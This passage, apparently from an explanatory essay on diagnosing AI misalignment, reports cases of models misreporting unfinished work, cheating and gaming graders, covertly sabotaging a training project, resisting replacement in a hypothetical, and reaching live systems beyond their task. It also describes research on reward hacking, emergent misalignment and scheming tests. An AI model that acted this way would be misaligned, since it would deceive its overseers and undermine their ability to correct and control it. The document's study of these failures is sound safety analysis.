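Under Christiano's definition, whether the agents were misaligned depends on what OpenAI wanted. If it wanted flags, the agents were trying to provide them, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's description supports calling them aligned. But OpenAI was running the test to learn how well its models could exploit particular flaws, and a flag obtained by cheating would have misled it about that. The case for calling the agents misaligned is therefore stronger, though it depends on whether they understood the test's purpose. Their efforts to fake the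 intended method suggest that they understood it well enough.

On the knowledge-based view, the agent that called the attack unethical and stayed out was not misaligned in that respect, even if it ran on the same model as agents that joined. A judgment of the whole model would have to describe how often its agents knowingly break the rules, and in what conditions.

The engineering view fits most of the evidence. The agents wrote openly about cheating, and OpenAI could find the behaviour once it looked. The agents' attempts to fool the grader resemble those of Med-AI, which hides its shortcuts only where it predicts a check, and Hollander still counts Med-AI's behaviour as bug-like. The investigation covered only one kind of test, which is too narrow to establish strategic deception.

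The hardest question is whether the agents had a wrong goal. *The Hugging Face Incident*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the event a textbook example of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its creators didn't intend. This explains the agents' persistence, but it doesn't easily explain why several volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, to gather information about the grader for the others. Many of these volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing by seeing the flag, so they may have had little to lose. But others had a large budget left and hesitated before agreeing.

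These agents may have had a goal of helping one another, which they could have learned from training in teamwork. Or they may have had no stable goal and just followed whatever plan was popular on the board. Researchers could investigate this by giving the research model unrelated tasks, with and without messages from other agents. But Wijk and colleagues could not query that model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either.

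## Telling what a system could not do from what it would not do

OpenAI's agents couldn't complete the impossible ExploitGym tasks, but they could have reported that they were stuck instead of cheating. To class the failed tasks as inability and the cheating as misalignment, an investigator needs a way to find out what a system could have done instead. Every sense of misalignment except the behavioural one requires this. Christiano's definition requires it because a system that tries and fails is still aligned in his sense, and the goal-based view does because incompetence can look like the pursuit of a wrong goal. Hollander needs it to explain why Med-AI's failure to recognise a rare disease isn't misalignment.

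### The Codex test

OpenAI researchers proposed a test in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced Codex, a language model trained on public code. They wanted to detect problems that would stay the same or get worse as models became more capable. They call a model "intent misaligned" with a user, meaning that it isn't trying to do what the user wants, if it meets these conditions:

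- The user would prefer output A, but the model produces output B.
- The model is capable of producing A.
- The model is capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

The researchers accept several kinds of evidence that a model has an ability. Someone may get the model to do the task by changing the prompt, by training it a little further on much less data than it originally learned from, or by altering its internals directly, which the researchers call "model surgery". These methods count only if they draw on an ability the model already has rather than add a new one. The evidence can also be indirect. If a model correctly answers questions in English about a French newspaper article, it must be able to read French, even if it has never produced a decent translation.

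A changed prompt is the clearest evidence because it doesn't change the model's weights. Further training is harder to interpret. Suppose the online shop's trained model couldn't convert Japanese yen, but does so correctly after training on 50 yen orders. It has probably learned the exchange rate from those orders. A chatbot that starts converting yen after the same training may have already learned the rate in earlier training. The amount of data doesn't distinguish these cases, since 50 examples are enough to teach a simple fact.

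The test does rule out ordinary bugs as misalignment. The shop's four-line program can't charge the right amount on a £50 order, and it has no way to tell what the owner wants.

### Codex and the buggy examples

The researchers tried the test on Codex with 158 short programming problems, each with a description, a correct solution and automatic checks. For 30 of them, they also wrote a solution with a subtle bug. One problem asks for a function that lists the planets between two given planets. The buggy solution works if the planet nearer the sun comes first, but returns an empty list if it comes second.

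Codex then attempted all 158 problems, sometimes after seeing three correct solutions to other problems, sometimes after three buggy ones, and sometimes with no examples. It wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little.

The problems were the same in every condition, so a lack of programming skill can't explain the gap. The gap also grew with model size, which is further evidence against that explanation, because a gap caused by inability should shrink as models get larger. The researchers concluded that they had found misalignment.

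Their evidence that Codex could tell what the user wanted is weaker. They assumed it could, because they believed a little more training would easily enable it to detect the instruction to write correct code. They also considered whether seeing the buggy examples had left Codex unable to write good code, since models often perform worse on unfamiliar input. They thought this unlikely, because Codex had learned from plenty of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bug, such as a single wrong character.

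A bigger difficulty is that Codex may not have been trying to do anything. OpenAI had trained it to continue text, and a likely continuation of buggy code is more buggy code. The researchers thought it made more sense to describe Codex as "trying" to continue the prompt than as "trying" to help the user. Their test can exclude inability, but it can't distinguish an unwanted aim from imitation or habit, so "intent misaligned" is a strong name for a system that may only be predicting the next word. The test is still useful to engineers, because none of these causes will necessarily go away when the model becomes more capable.

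### A job left unfinished

Models now follow instructions far better than Codex did, but people can use the same method on them. In an invented example, the online shop has 12 web pages that mention shipping charges, and a developer asks a coding assistant to update them all to match a new rule. The assistant updates the nine pages that have automatic tests, leaves the other three unchanged, and reports that the job is finished.

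Suppose the developer then asks for only the three pages, and the assistant gets them wrong every time, even with detailed instructions and a worked example. This would be good evidence of a capability failure. Perhaps the pages are in an old format that the assistant can't edit.

Suppose instead that it updates the three pages correctly when she asks for them separately. It has the skill, so she has to look for another explanation. She repeats the original request several times with one change, then several times with a different one.

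| Change to the original request | Result | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A list of all 12 pages stays in view throughout | The assistant still leaves out three | It had not lost track of the pages, which would have been a capability failure |
| A sentence explains that pages without tests matter just as much | The assistant still leaves out three | It had not misunderstood what she wanted, which would have been a mistake |
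| A sentence warns that somebody will open every page afterwards | The assistant updates all 12 | It can do the whole job, and does so when it expects a check |

By the Codex test, the assistant is misaligned. If the list had solved the problem, the same behaviour on the original request would have counted as a capability failure.

The false report should be judged separately from the unfinished work. An assistant that can't edit three pages can still say that it didn't edit them, if it can tell which pages it changed. One unfinished job may therefore involve both a capability failure and misalignment. When coding agents misreport their work, as many did in Tang and colleagues' study, the question is whether they could have checked and described it accurately, which is often easier than doing it.

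### Models that admit it when asked

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research described many real cases of this kind in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He had mostly used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 for long, difficult tasks whose results were hard to check. The models often oversold their work, played down problems, or stopped early and claimed to have finished. But if he asked whether they had completed the full instructions, they typically replied at once that they hadn't.

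In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to "async", a style of code in which one operation can pause while others continue, and to make the program interruptible. The model wrote async versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It added no way to interrupt anything and ran no tests. The existing tests passed because the code they covered hadn't changed. In its report, the model described the leftover functions as a way to keep the program compatible with older code. When he asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it admitted it had not.

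Another time, a model built a set of questions that were supposed to take several steps to answer, but the questions gave away one of the steps. It showed Greenblatt a neatly formatted sample without comment. When he asked whether there were any issues, it identified the flaw immediately.

In both cases, the model gave a truthful report when the prompt was changed, so it was able to give one. Greenblatt infers that the models may know "at some level" that they haven't finished. He isn't sure how easily they can access that knowledge while writing their reports, and his question may instead make them check for the first time. He suspects that training caused the untruthful reports. If graders couldn't easily check a piece of work, a model may have scored better by skipping a part that might visibly fail and not mentioning it. He calls the resulting tendency "apparent-success-seeking", though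 he doubts that it amounts to a single coherent goal.

Greenblatt acknowledges that for many of his examples it isn't clear how much of the problem is alignment and how much is capability. Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly incomplete than Opus 4.5 did, and he attributes most of the improvement to its larger context window (the amount of text a model can work with at once), which is a gain in capability. But Opus 4.6 tended to stop after about 500,000 to 700,000 tokens when it had room for a million, so lack of space can't fully explain the unfinished tasks. He also found that these problems were most common on tasks near the limit of what a model could manage, where genuine inability is also most likely.

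One programmer who commented on the post reported that Opus 4.6 would reject the proper solution to a problem as too large a change and put in a quick patch instead. When the programmer made it undo the patch, it produced the proper solution, usually in less time than the patch had taken. This is convincing evidence that the model was able to produce the proper solution. But the same programmer had never got it to finish a restructuring that affected more than about 100 places in the code. That looks more like a capability failure, although the model didn't report leaving those jobs incomplete either.

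A commenter who works at an AI company accepted Greenblatt's observations but put "misaligned" in quotation marks, arguing that many traditional ideas of misalignment don't cover a model that makes only a superficial effort at tasks that are hard to evaluate. The commenter added that current models don't scheme against their developers and generally admit their mistakes if asked. Greenblatt agreed with much of this. Another commenter thought Greenblatt's concerns "straddle the boundary" between alignment and capabilities, and doubted that the distinction was the best guide to what safety researchers should work on.

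Models were less forthcoming in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat in its cybersecurity tests, the models didn't reliably acknowledge the attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. AISI suggests that some models may have misunderstood what the rules allowed, but that doesn't explain every case. The Decoder notes that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions, then carried them out anyway.

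### What cheating rates reveal

If two models are about equally able and one cheats much more often, the difference presumably comes from propensity. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and both are among the strongest models available to the public. Two related models, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 1.1% and 18.6% of runs, respectively.

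AISI's results support the same interpretation. Every model it analyzed tried to cheat at least some of the time, but cheating didn't consistently rise or fall with capability. AISI concludes that developers' training techniques substantially influence cheating.

Still, Astra's low rate doesn't prove that Neon could have behaved as well, because models of similar overall ability can differ in a particular skill. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. This was misconduct if the agent knew that the team needed the file, but it may have been poor at checking whether files were still needed.

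Neon's own good runs would be better evidence that it could have behaved properly. Gray Swan repeated each version of a scenario five times, according to Faisal. If Neon cheated in two of the five runs and behaved properly in the other three, it was evidently able to behave properly. The average score doesn't show whether this happened. A model would score 8.0% if it cheated every time in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the rest, but it could also score 8.0% by cheating occasionally in all of them.

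Experiments that change one condition while keeping the model the same come closer to the Codex test. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents shared a record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. The share rose to 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed. Seeing the cheat gave them a method, and perhaps the impression that cheating was allowed, but it presumably didn't make them any worse at solving the problem honestly. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% cheated, which is harder to explain as a misunderstanding of what was allowed.

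Explicit instructions can test whether agents cheat because they don't know what people want. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three different prompts. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, so the models could often refrain. Unclear instructions can hardly explain the cheating that remained. In four models, however, prompts against cheating increased it.

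All of these rates depend on somebody noticing the cheating. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) points out that human reviewers and AI judges can both be unreliable, and tries to avoid the problem by planting opportunities to cheat in ways that a program can detect automatically. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that its figures show what its tool detected and aren't absolute claims about any model. A model that cheats subtly may therefore score better than one that cheats clumsily, so differences in ability can affect even a measure of propensity.

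### Abilities that nobody has drawn out

If researchers try ten prompts and none produces the right output, they have learned only that those ten prompts don't work. An eleventh prompt or a little more training might produce it, or the system might be holding back on purpose. A conclusion that the system lacks the capability is therefore always provisional. The Codex paper allows for this by describing its conditions as sufficient for misalignment, which means that a model can fail to meet them and still be misaligned.

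Greenblatt's attempts to make Opus 4.5 finish its work show how much effort it can take to find out what a model can do. He first instructed it to be thorough, but it often ignored the instructions. He then added a checklist, had another copy of the model review the work, and blocked it from stopping until it output a statement that it had completed the checklist. The statement was sometimes false. His final setup mostly solved the problem, but made the work slower and more bloated. Anyone who had stopped after the first prompt would have underestimated what the model could do.

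People can also overestimate a model's ability. When they weren't told not to cheat, the models Kouremetis tested passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but they solved only 26.1% without cheating. An investigator who took every pass as proof of ability would conclude that a model could do tasks it had never done honestly, and might then mistake inability for unwillingness.

The blog post *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* applies similar reasoning to chatbots that invent facts. Chatbots are able to write "I don't know", and the post cites evidence that their internal activity when they make something up resembles their activity when they lie. They guess because training rewarded lucky guesses and gave no reward for admitting ignorance. If this is right, many of the false statements that the CSIS primer calls failures of reliability would count as misalignment by the Codex test.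 A reader objected that any departure from ideal behaviour might then count, even in "old school buggy code". The test clearly excludes the old code, because it couldn't have done anything else, but is less satisfying when applied to a chatbot that may be guessing out of habit.

On the hardest tasks, nobody may be able to apply the test, because showing that a system could have produced A requires being able to recognise A. Commenting on Greenblatt's post, Wei Dai distinguished an AI system that doesn't try very hard at alignment research from one that tries hard and makes innocent mistakes. He thought the mistakes might be more dangerous, because people can notice a lack of effort on easier tasks, but a system that tries hard might produce flawed solutions that look good both to people and to itself.

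## Telling a consistent wrong goal from scattered error

A system that could have behaved better may not have a wrong goal; it may just fail in a different way each time. If a goal is behind the failures, they should show a pattern, as they did when the CoinRun agent kept running to the right in level after level. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a measurement in *The Hot Mess of AI*, which came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They asked whether capable models will fail by consistently pursuing goals nobody intended, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions don't serve any goal.

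### Bias and variance

The method splits a model's error into two parts, using a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely the individual answers scatter around that average.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 100, and we ask two models the question many times. The first always outputs 120. The second outputs 80 half the time and 120 the other half. Every answer from either model is off by 20, so both have a mean squared error of 20², or 400. The first model's average answer is 120, which gives a squared bias of 400 and no variance. The second model's average is 100, so it has no bias and a variance of 400.

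The paper's main measure, "error-incoherence", is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over a set of questions:

error-incoherence = total variance ÷ total error

The first model scores 0 and the second scores 1. A model that alternates between 110 and 130 would have a squared bias of 400 and a variance of 100, so it would score 100 ÷ 500, or 0.2.

Statisticians usually estimate variance by training a model several times. Hägele and colleagues instead asked one trained model the same question repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, because a language model's answers vary partly by chance. For multiple-choice questions, they adapted the formula to work with probabilities. For coding tasks, they recorded whether the model's code passed each automatic test. If the code passes a test in 15 of 30 runs, half of the error is bias and half is variance. If it fails in all 30, the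 error is entirely bias, even if it fails only because the model can't do the task.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. Newer models have since overtaken all of these. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 software repairs, and questions about safety-relevant attitudes, such as whether the model minds being disconnected. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers almost every time.

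Their most robust finding is that, on every kind of task tested, errors became more scattered the longer models reasoned or the more actions they took. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more scattered than the shorter ones, though about equally accurate. Giving a model a larger allowance for reasoning slightly reduced the scatter in most cases. Averaging several answers reduced it too, but that is little help once an agent has taken an action it can't undo, such as deleting a file.

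On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as scattered or more so, although the trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors overall, but on hard questions the variance fell more slowly than the bias.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Making these models larger also reduced bias faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. They also cite an earlier survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less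 coherent, but the survey recorded only the impressions of eleven people.

### From scatter to industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry about developers training AI to pursue badly chosen goals, and they think their results make research on reward hacking relatively more important.

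The blogger RobertM made the most detailed criticism in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He points out that error-incoherence is a ratio, so a model that hardly ever errs can score close to 1 if its tiny bias is even smaller than its tiny variance. He doesn't find such a score reassuring about what a very capable model might pursue. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replied that this would be a much better situation, because any wrong goal the model pursued would not be consistent across copies or over time.

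RobertM also objects that bias can come from a lack of ability. The smallest models in the imitation experiment missed the target because they couldn't follow the path to it, which isn't evidence that they had a different goal. An ordinary bug can also cause bias. The online shop's four-line program charges £4 too much on every order of exactly £50. Its squared error on those orders is always 16, all of it bias, so it scores 0, as would a system that consistently pursued a wrong goal. A low score therefore isn't enough to establish that a system has a goal.

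A high score can't rule out a consistent wrong goal either, because a system can pursue one goal by varied means. An office agent that aims to avoid being replaced by a newer model might exaggerate its own results in one run, hide the newer model's test scores in another, and persuade a manager to delay the decision in a third. These actions look unrelated, but an investigator who checks whether the replacement went ahead will find the same outcome every time.

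Sohl-Dickstein argues that a deceptive schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently achieve an outcome people don't want. This is right if investigators measure that outcome. But RobertM replied to a commenter that a schemer might look friendly and inconsistent while anyone was measuring it. Another commenter noted that acting at random is sometimes the best strategy, as in games where a predictable player loses.

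One commenter offered a better defence of the paper. If very capable systems tend to be good at pursuing whatever goal they have, their failures should be consistent, as the CoinRun agent's were, so scattered failures are some evidence against that tendency. The commenter still thought a fair summary would call the results "extremely weak evidence" that far more capable systems will fail more often through confusion than through scheming. This seems about right, because the experiments mostly used tasks with clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives for those tasks were not seriously wrong. We can learn from the results how models get such tasks wrong, but not how often training on a faulty reward gives a model a wrong goal.

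The finding on reasoning length is also disputed. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly lead to more of the available answers than a short one. The extra scatter would then come from the questions, and we would learn little about the models from it. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that "incoherence" covers three different problems. An agent may lose track of something it read earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or understand the situation and do harm anyway. The post predicts that losing track explains most of the scatter in long tasks. To test this, researchers could repeat the forgotten information just before the agent acts, and separately give the agent an easy way to ask for more.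 Any failures that remained would be more likely to reflect a problem with the model's values. The author had not run these tests.

The research team accepted some of the criticism. One member wrote that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, since the team had not studied whether a model's errors fit together within a single run. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for sloppy parts of the blog post accompanying the paper, which the team revised. He still expects measured trends to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do, though most of his critics disagree.

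### Harm that spreads beyond its training

Some failures have a pattern without an obvious goal. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 coding tasks. Each answer contained code with a security flaw and no comment about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. In reply to harmless questions unrelated to code, it also sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave violent or illegal advice, and praised Nazi ideology. The researchers call this "emergent misalignment".

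They measured it with eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm, and a similar judge filtered out incoherent ones. The retrained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. These figures depend heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the 20% rate came from selected questions and fell to 6% on a broader set of 48.

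Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. A third group, trained to comply with harmful requests, did so but did not show the same broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the intent implied by the training data matters, not just its content.

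They also describe the resulting behaviour as "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed". It is misalignment in the behavioural sense, but a doubtful case for anyone who requires a wrong goal. Such behaviour is also a problem for the measure in the *Hot Mess* paper. Suppose a retrained model gives a harmful answer to a question one time in five. If we count a harmful answer as 1 and a harmless one as 0, the error is 0.2, of which 0.04 is squared bias and 0.16 is variance. The model scores 0.8, the share of the error that is variance, so its behaviour looks mostly like random scatter. Yet the original model never gave such an answer, and a specific kind of training made the retrained one do so repeatedly.

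### Why the harm spreads

One explanation is that the model has learned to play a bad character. Language models learn to imitate many kinds of people from their training text, and writing insecure code for an unsuspecting user fits a malicious character better than a helpful one. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI compared models' internal activity before and after such training. They found a pattern they call a "toxic persona" feature, which controlled the behaviour most strongly and could predict whether a model would show it. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored alignment.

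Nadaf contrasts this explanation with another, in which the spread is a by-product of training. Adjusting a model to write insecure code may change parts of it that also affect other behaviour, without any inference about a character. To test this, he looked for persona-related patterns in a model with 14 billion parameters before training it on harmful data. Blocking those patterns throughout that training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random patterns of the same size changed nothing. Adding the persona patterns to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

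These results are good evidence that something already in the model helps the harm to spread. But blocking the patterns also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was trained on, so the intervention was not very selective. In this model, training on insecure code presented as educational also produced at least as many misaligned answers as training on ordinary insecure code (4.5% to 8.0%, against 1.8% to 5.2%). This doesn't fit well with the idea that implied intent makes the difference, at least in a model of that size.

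Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. They had models answer a questionnaire about morality while playing 100 different people, and asked every question ten times. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 73% of the time, up from 19%, and its repeated answers became less stable. Across four model families, a measure of stability fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code, but it also fell by 60% after training on secure code, so much of the instability seems to come from further training of any kind. Harmful training can thus both push a model in a particular direction and scatter its answers.

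*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) offers a more sceptical explanation, reporting that emergent misalignment is sensitive to superficial features of the training data. A few good examples at first seemed to remove it almost immediately, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the researchers matched the lengths, models could switch repeatedly between misaligned and aligned behaviour.

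Even the size of the effect is uncertain, because it varies with the judge, the scoring threshold and the questions. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tried to measure it more carefully in eight models and 13 sets of training data. They scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, flattery and hostility to humans, and checked whether the models had lost ability. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could behave very differently, which would be unexpected if they shared a single pattern of "badness". The team considers the cause still contested, partly because researchers have tested the rival explanations on different models and data.

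### When a goal is the best prediction

Dung borrowed Daniel Dennett's idea of a goal, which lets us decide whether a system has one without knowing what goes on inside it. We can predict a chess program's moves from the physics of its circuits, or from its design if we have read the code, but it is usually easier to assume that the program wants to win and will choose a good move. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. On his view, we are justified in saying a system has a goal to the extent that this helps us predict what it will do.

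MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this into a calculation. Langosco and colleagues' test had asked whether a system was more likely to be an agent or a mere device, whereas this measure gives a degree. It compares two predictions of a system's behaviour. One assumes that the system is pursuing a certain goal with some level of skill and is otherwise as random as possible. The other assumes that it picks every action by pure chance. In simplified form:

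goal-directedness = average of [log P(action | goal, skill) − log P(action | chance)]

The calculation uses whichever level of skill gives the best prediction, so a clumsy system can still count as having a goal.

In the paper's example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which, chosen at random, contains cheese. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction that assumes it wants cheese has an average log probability of −0.50, and treating both moves as equally likely gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's position.

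The mouse that always finds the cheese goes left in about half of the trials and right in the rest. Its movements alone would look as scattered as a series of coin tosses, but its goal predicts every move. This is the approach's main advantage over counting how often a system repeats an action.

The measure has serious limits, which MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. Investigators have to choose which outcomes to measure, and if they leave out the one the system is pursuing, its score may be misleadingly low. If they measure the system's own actions, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, because its goal can be described as doing exactly that. The shop's program would then have the goal of charging £4 on a £50 order. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues warn that we would learn little from measuring a language model against the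 text it writes.

The measure also describes behaviour only in the situations tested. In CoinRun's training levels, the goal of getting the coin and the goal of going right predicted the same moves, so the measure could not have distinguished them. The calculation may be impractical for large systems, and the experiments so far used a grid of 40 squares.

The intentional stance predicts only some of the behavior of Betley and colleagues' model. We can predict its remarks about enslaving humans better by assuming that it has a malicious character than by knowing that it writes insecure code. But this assumption fails for most of the model's answers, which are harmless. The assumption also doesn't identify any particular outcome that the harmful answers would bring about.

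### Intentions in staged tests

Much of the evidence that AI systems have goals of their own comes from staged scenarios. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argued that the ape researchers too readily saw human traits in the animals, relied too much on anecdotes, and lacked a strong theory to test. They warned people studying AI scheming against the same mistakes. Like a chimpanzee signing a sentence, a transcript in which a model writes about protecting itself can be striking but hard to interpret.

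A later set of tests from Anthropic and its collaborators avoids some of these problems. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) placed 12 models in a fictional AI laboratory for 20 runs each. A project there was about to remove a model's internal representations connected with introspection, and the agent found records of its own earlier objections. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the data for the procedure with zeros, so that the training would appear to succeed but remove nothing. It reported success and admitted the change only when asked directly.

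Gemini interfered with the project in 19 of its 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once. The other ten models never hid interference, though most sometimes interfered and told the team. Gemini's methods varied between runs and included editing configuration files, inserting zeros, and rewriting the production code. We would expect a goal to produce different actions with a common purpose, and 20 runs are much better evidence of this pattern than an anecdote.

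But the goal may have come from the scenario. The agent read that it had objected to the experiment twice and that the project leader had then restricted its right to post. A model that is good at continuing a story might sabotage the project because that is what the character would do. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini also wrote that it might be in a test. It sabotaged the project covertly in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, which is too small a difference to show whether suspicion affected its behavior. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures, and adjusted this one mainly while testing Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so they warn against using the rates to rank models.

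GPT-5.5 behaved much less consistently in a second scenario, where it was working on the laptop of a founder who was closing his company and had quietly paid himself $35,000. In one run, it sent investors a misleading figure and removed the payment from a spreadsheet. In another, it refused to send the figure. In a third, it sent the figure but later warned the investors against relying on it, although the founder had told it to stop. No single goal easily explains all three runs. However, an AI system played the founder and improvised his messages, so GPT-5.5 may have been responding to differences between the conversations.

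### Experiments that could decide

These cases suggest what investigators could do to find out whether a goal, random error or an ordinary bug is behind repeated failures.

| Experiment | Wrong goal | Scattered error | Consistent bug or habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the task, and compare final outcomes as well as actions | Actions may vary, but outcomes agree | Both vary | Both stay much the same |
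| Block the system's usual route | It finds another route to the same outcome | Failures show no common direction | It repeats the blocked action, or the failure stops |
| Repeat the relevant instruction just before it acts | It continues, or hides its actions better | Failures become rarer if it had lost track | Little changes |
| Give it more ability or time | It reaches the wrong outcome more reliably | Failures usually become rarer | The same failure remains |

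Blocking a route is probably the most informative test, because neither chance nor a fixed habit would easily produce a new route to the same outcome. The Gemini scenario came close to this test, since the agent turned to sabotage after losing its permission to object. To find out whether the goal came from the story, researchers could remove the earlier objections from the records, or change them to objections about something trivial, such as the colour of a chart. If Gemini still sabotaged only the removal of introspection, that would be evidence that the goal was its own. If it sabotaged whatever its character had supposedly objected to, it would more likely be acting out the character it had been given.

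## What the label changes in repair, reporting and law

The experiments that distinguish a wrong goal from scattered error or an ordinary bug can take weeks. Whether they are worth running depends on what a developer, regulator or court has to decide next.

### Choosing a repair

Engineers fix an implementation bug by correcting the code. They fix a specification bug by rewriting the specification, and they also have to retrain the system if it was trained on the old one. For a capability failure, developers can improve the training or take the task away from the system. For a mistake, they can give the system the information it lacked, such as a note about which files other teams still use. If a system knowingly goes against what people want, developers need to restrict its access while they change its training. These restrictions matter most with strategic deception, because more training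 may only teach the system to hide the deception better.

A case from the summer of 2026 shows how a wrong diagnosis can leave a cause in place. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found six in which Claude models had reached the live systems of three organisations. The models' task was to break into a practice system and find a hidden string. According to the prompt, they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left a route to the internet open. The models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. TechFeed attributes the incidents mainly to the failed containment, not to a deliberate attack.

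On that diagnosis, the repair is to close the route, which would have prevented all six runs. But Opus 4.7 carried on with its task even after recognising that it had probably reached a real production system, and closing the route doesn't change that behaviour. A customer might later give the same model internet access, with nothing misconfigured, to test the customer's own website. If the model came across a password for a supplier's server, it might use it, even after noticing that it had left its task.

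Calling all six runs misalignment and only retraining the models would be just as incomplete, because the route would still be open and a model that believed its prompt could use it again. The incident needs separate repairs for an implementation bug in the configuration, a mistake by models that believed a false statement, and, at least in Opus 4.7's case, behaviour that looks like misalignment in the knowledge-based sense. The models were also running without Anthropic's usual misuse filters and monitoring, so the runs are weak evidence of what customers would see.

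Developers can put off the diagnosis by repairing everything at once. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it tightened isolation and network controls, expanded monitoring, and strengthened its alignment training and thresholds. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted one on 28 August. Making all these changes together is sensible in an emergency, but it is expensive. If no further intrusion follows, nobody can tell which change prevented it, or whether the models have stopped attempting intrusions or still attempt them and fail.

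The forum post *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* criticises people who dismiss the intrusion as only an engineering failure. It compares them to someone who sees dragons burn down a town and says that of course dragons do that if nobody chains them properly. The post also reports that on 19 July a more capable OpenAI model, of the Astra class, hacked OpenAI's own systems. A second intrusion by a different model within a week suggests that closing one route isn't enough. But it can't show how much training contributed, because both models also worked within the same company's infrastructure.

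### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead without asking permission, and to use outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. But it was better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help.

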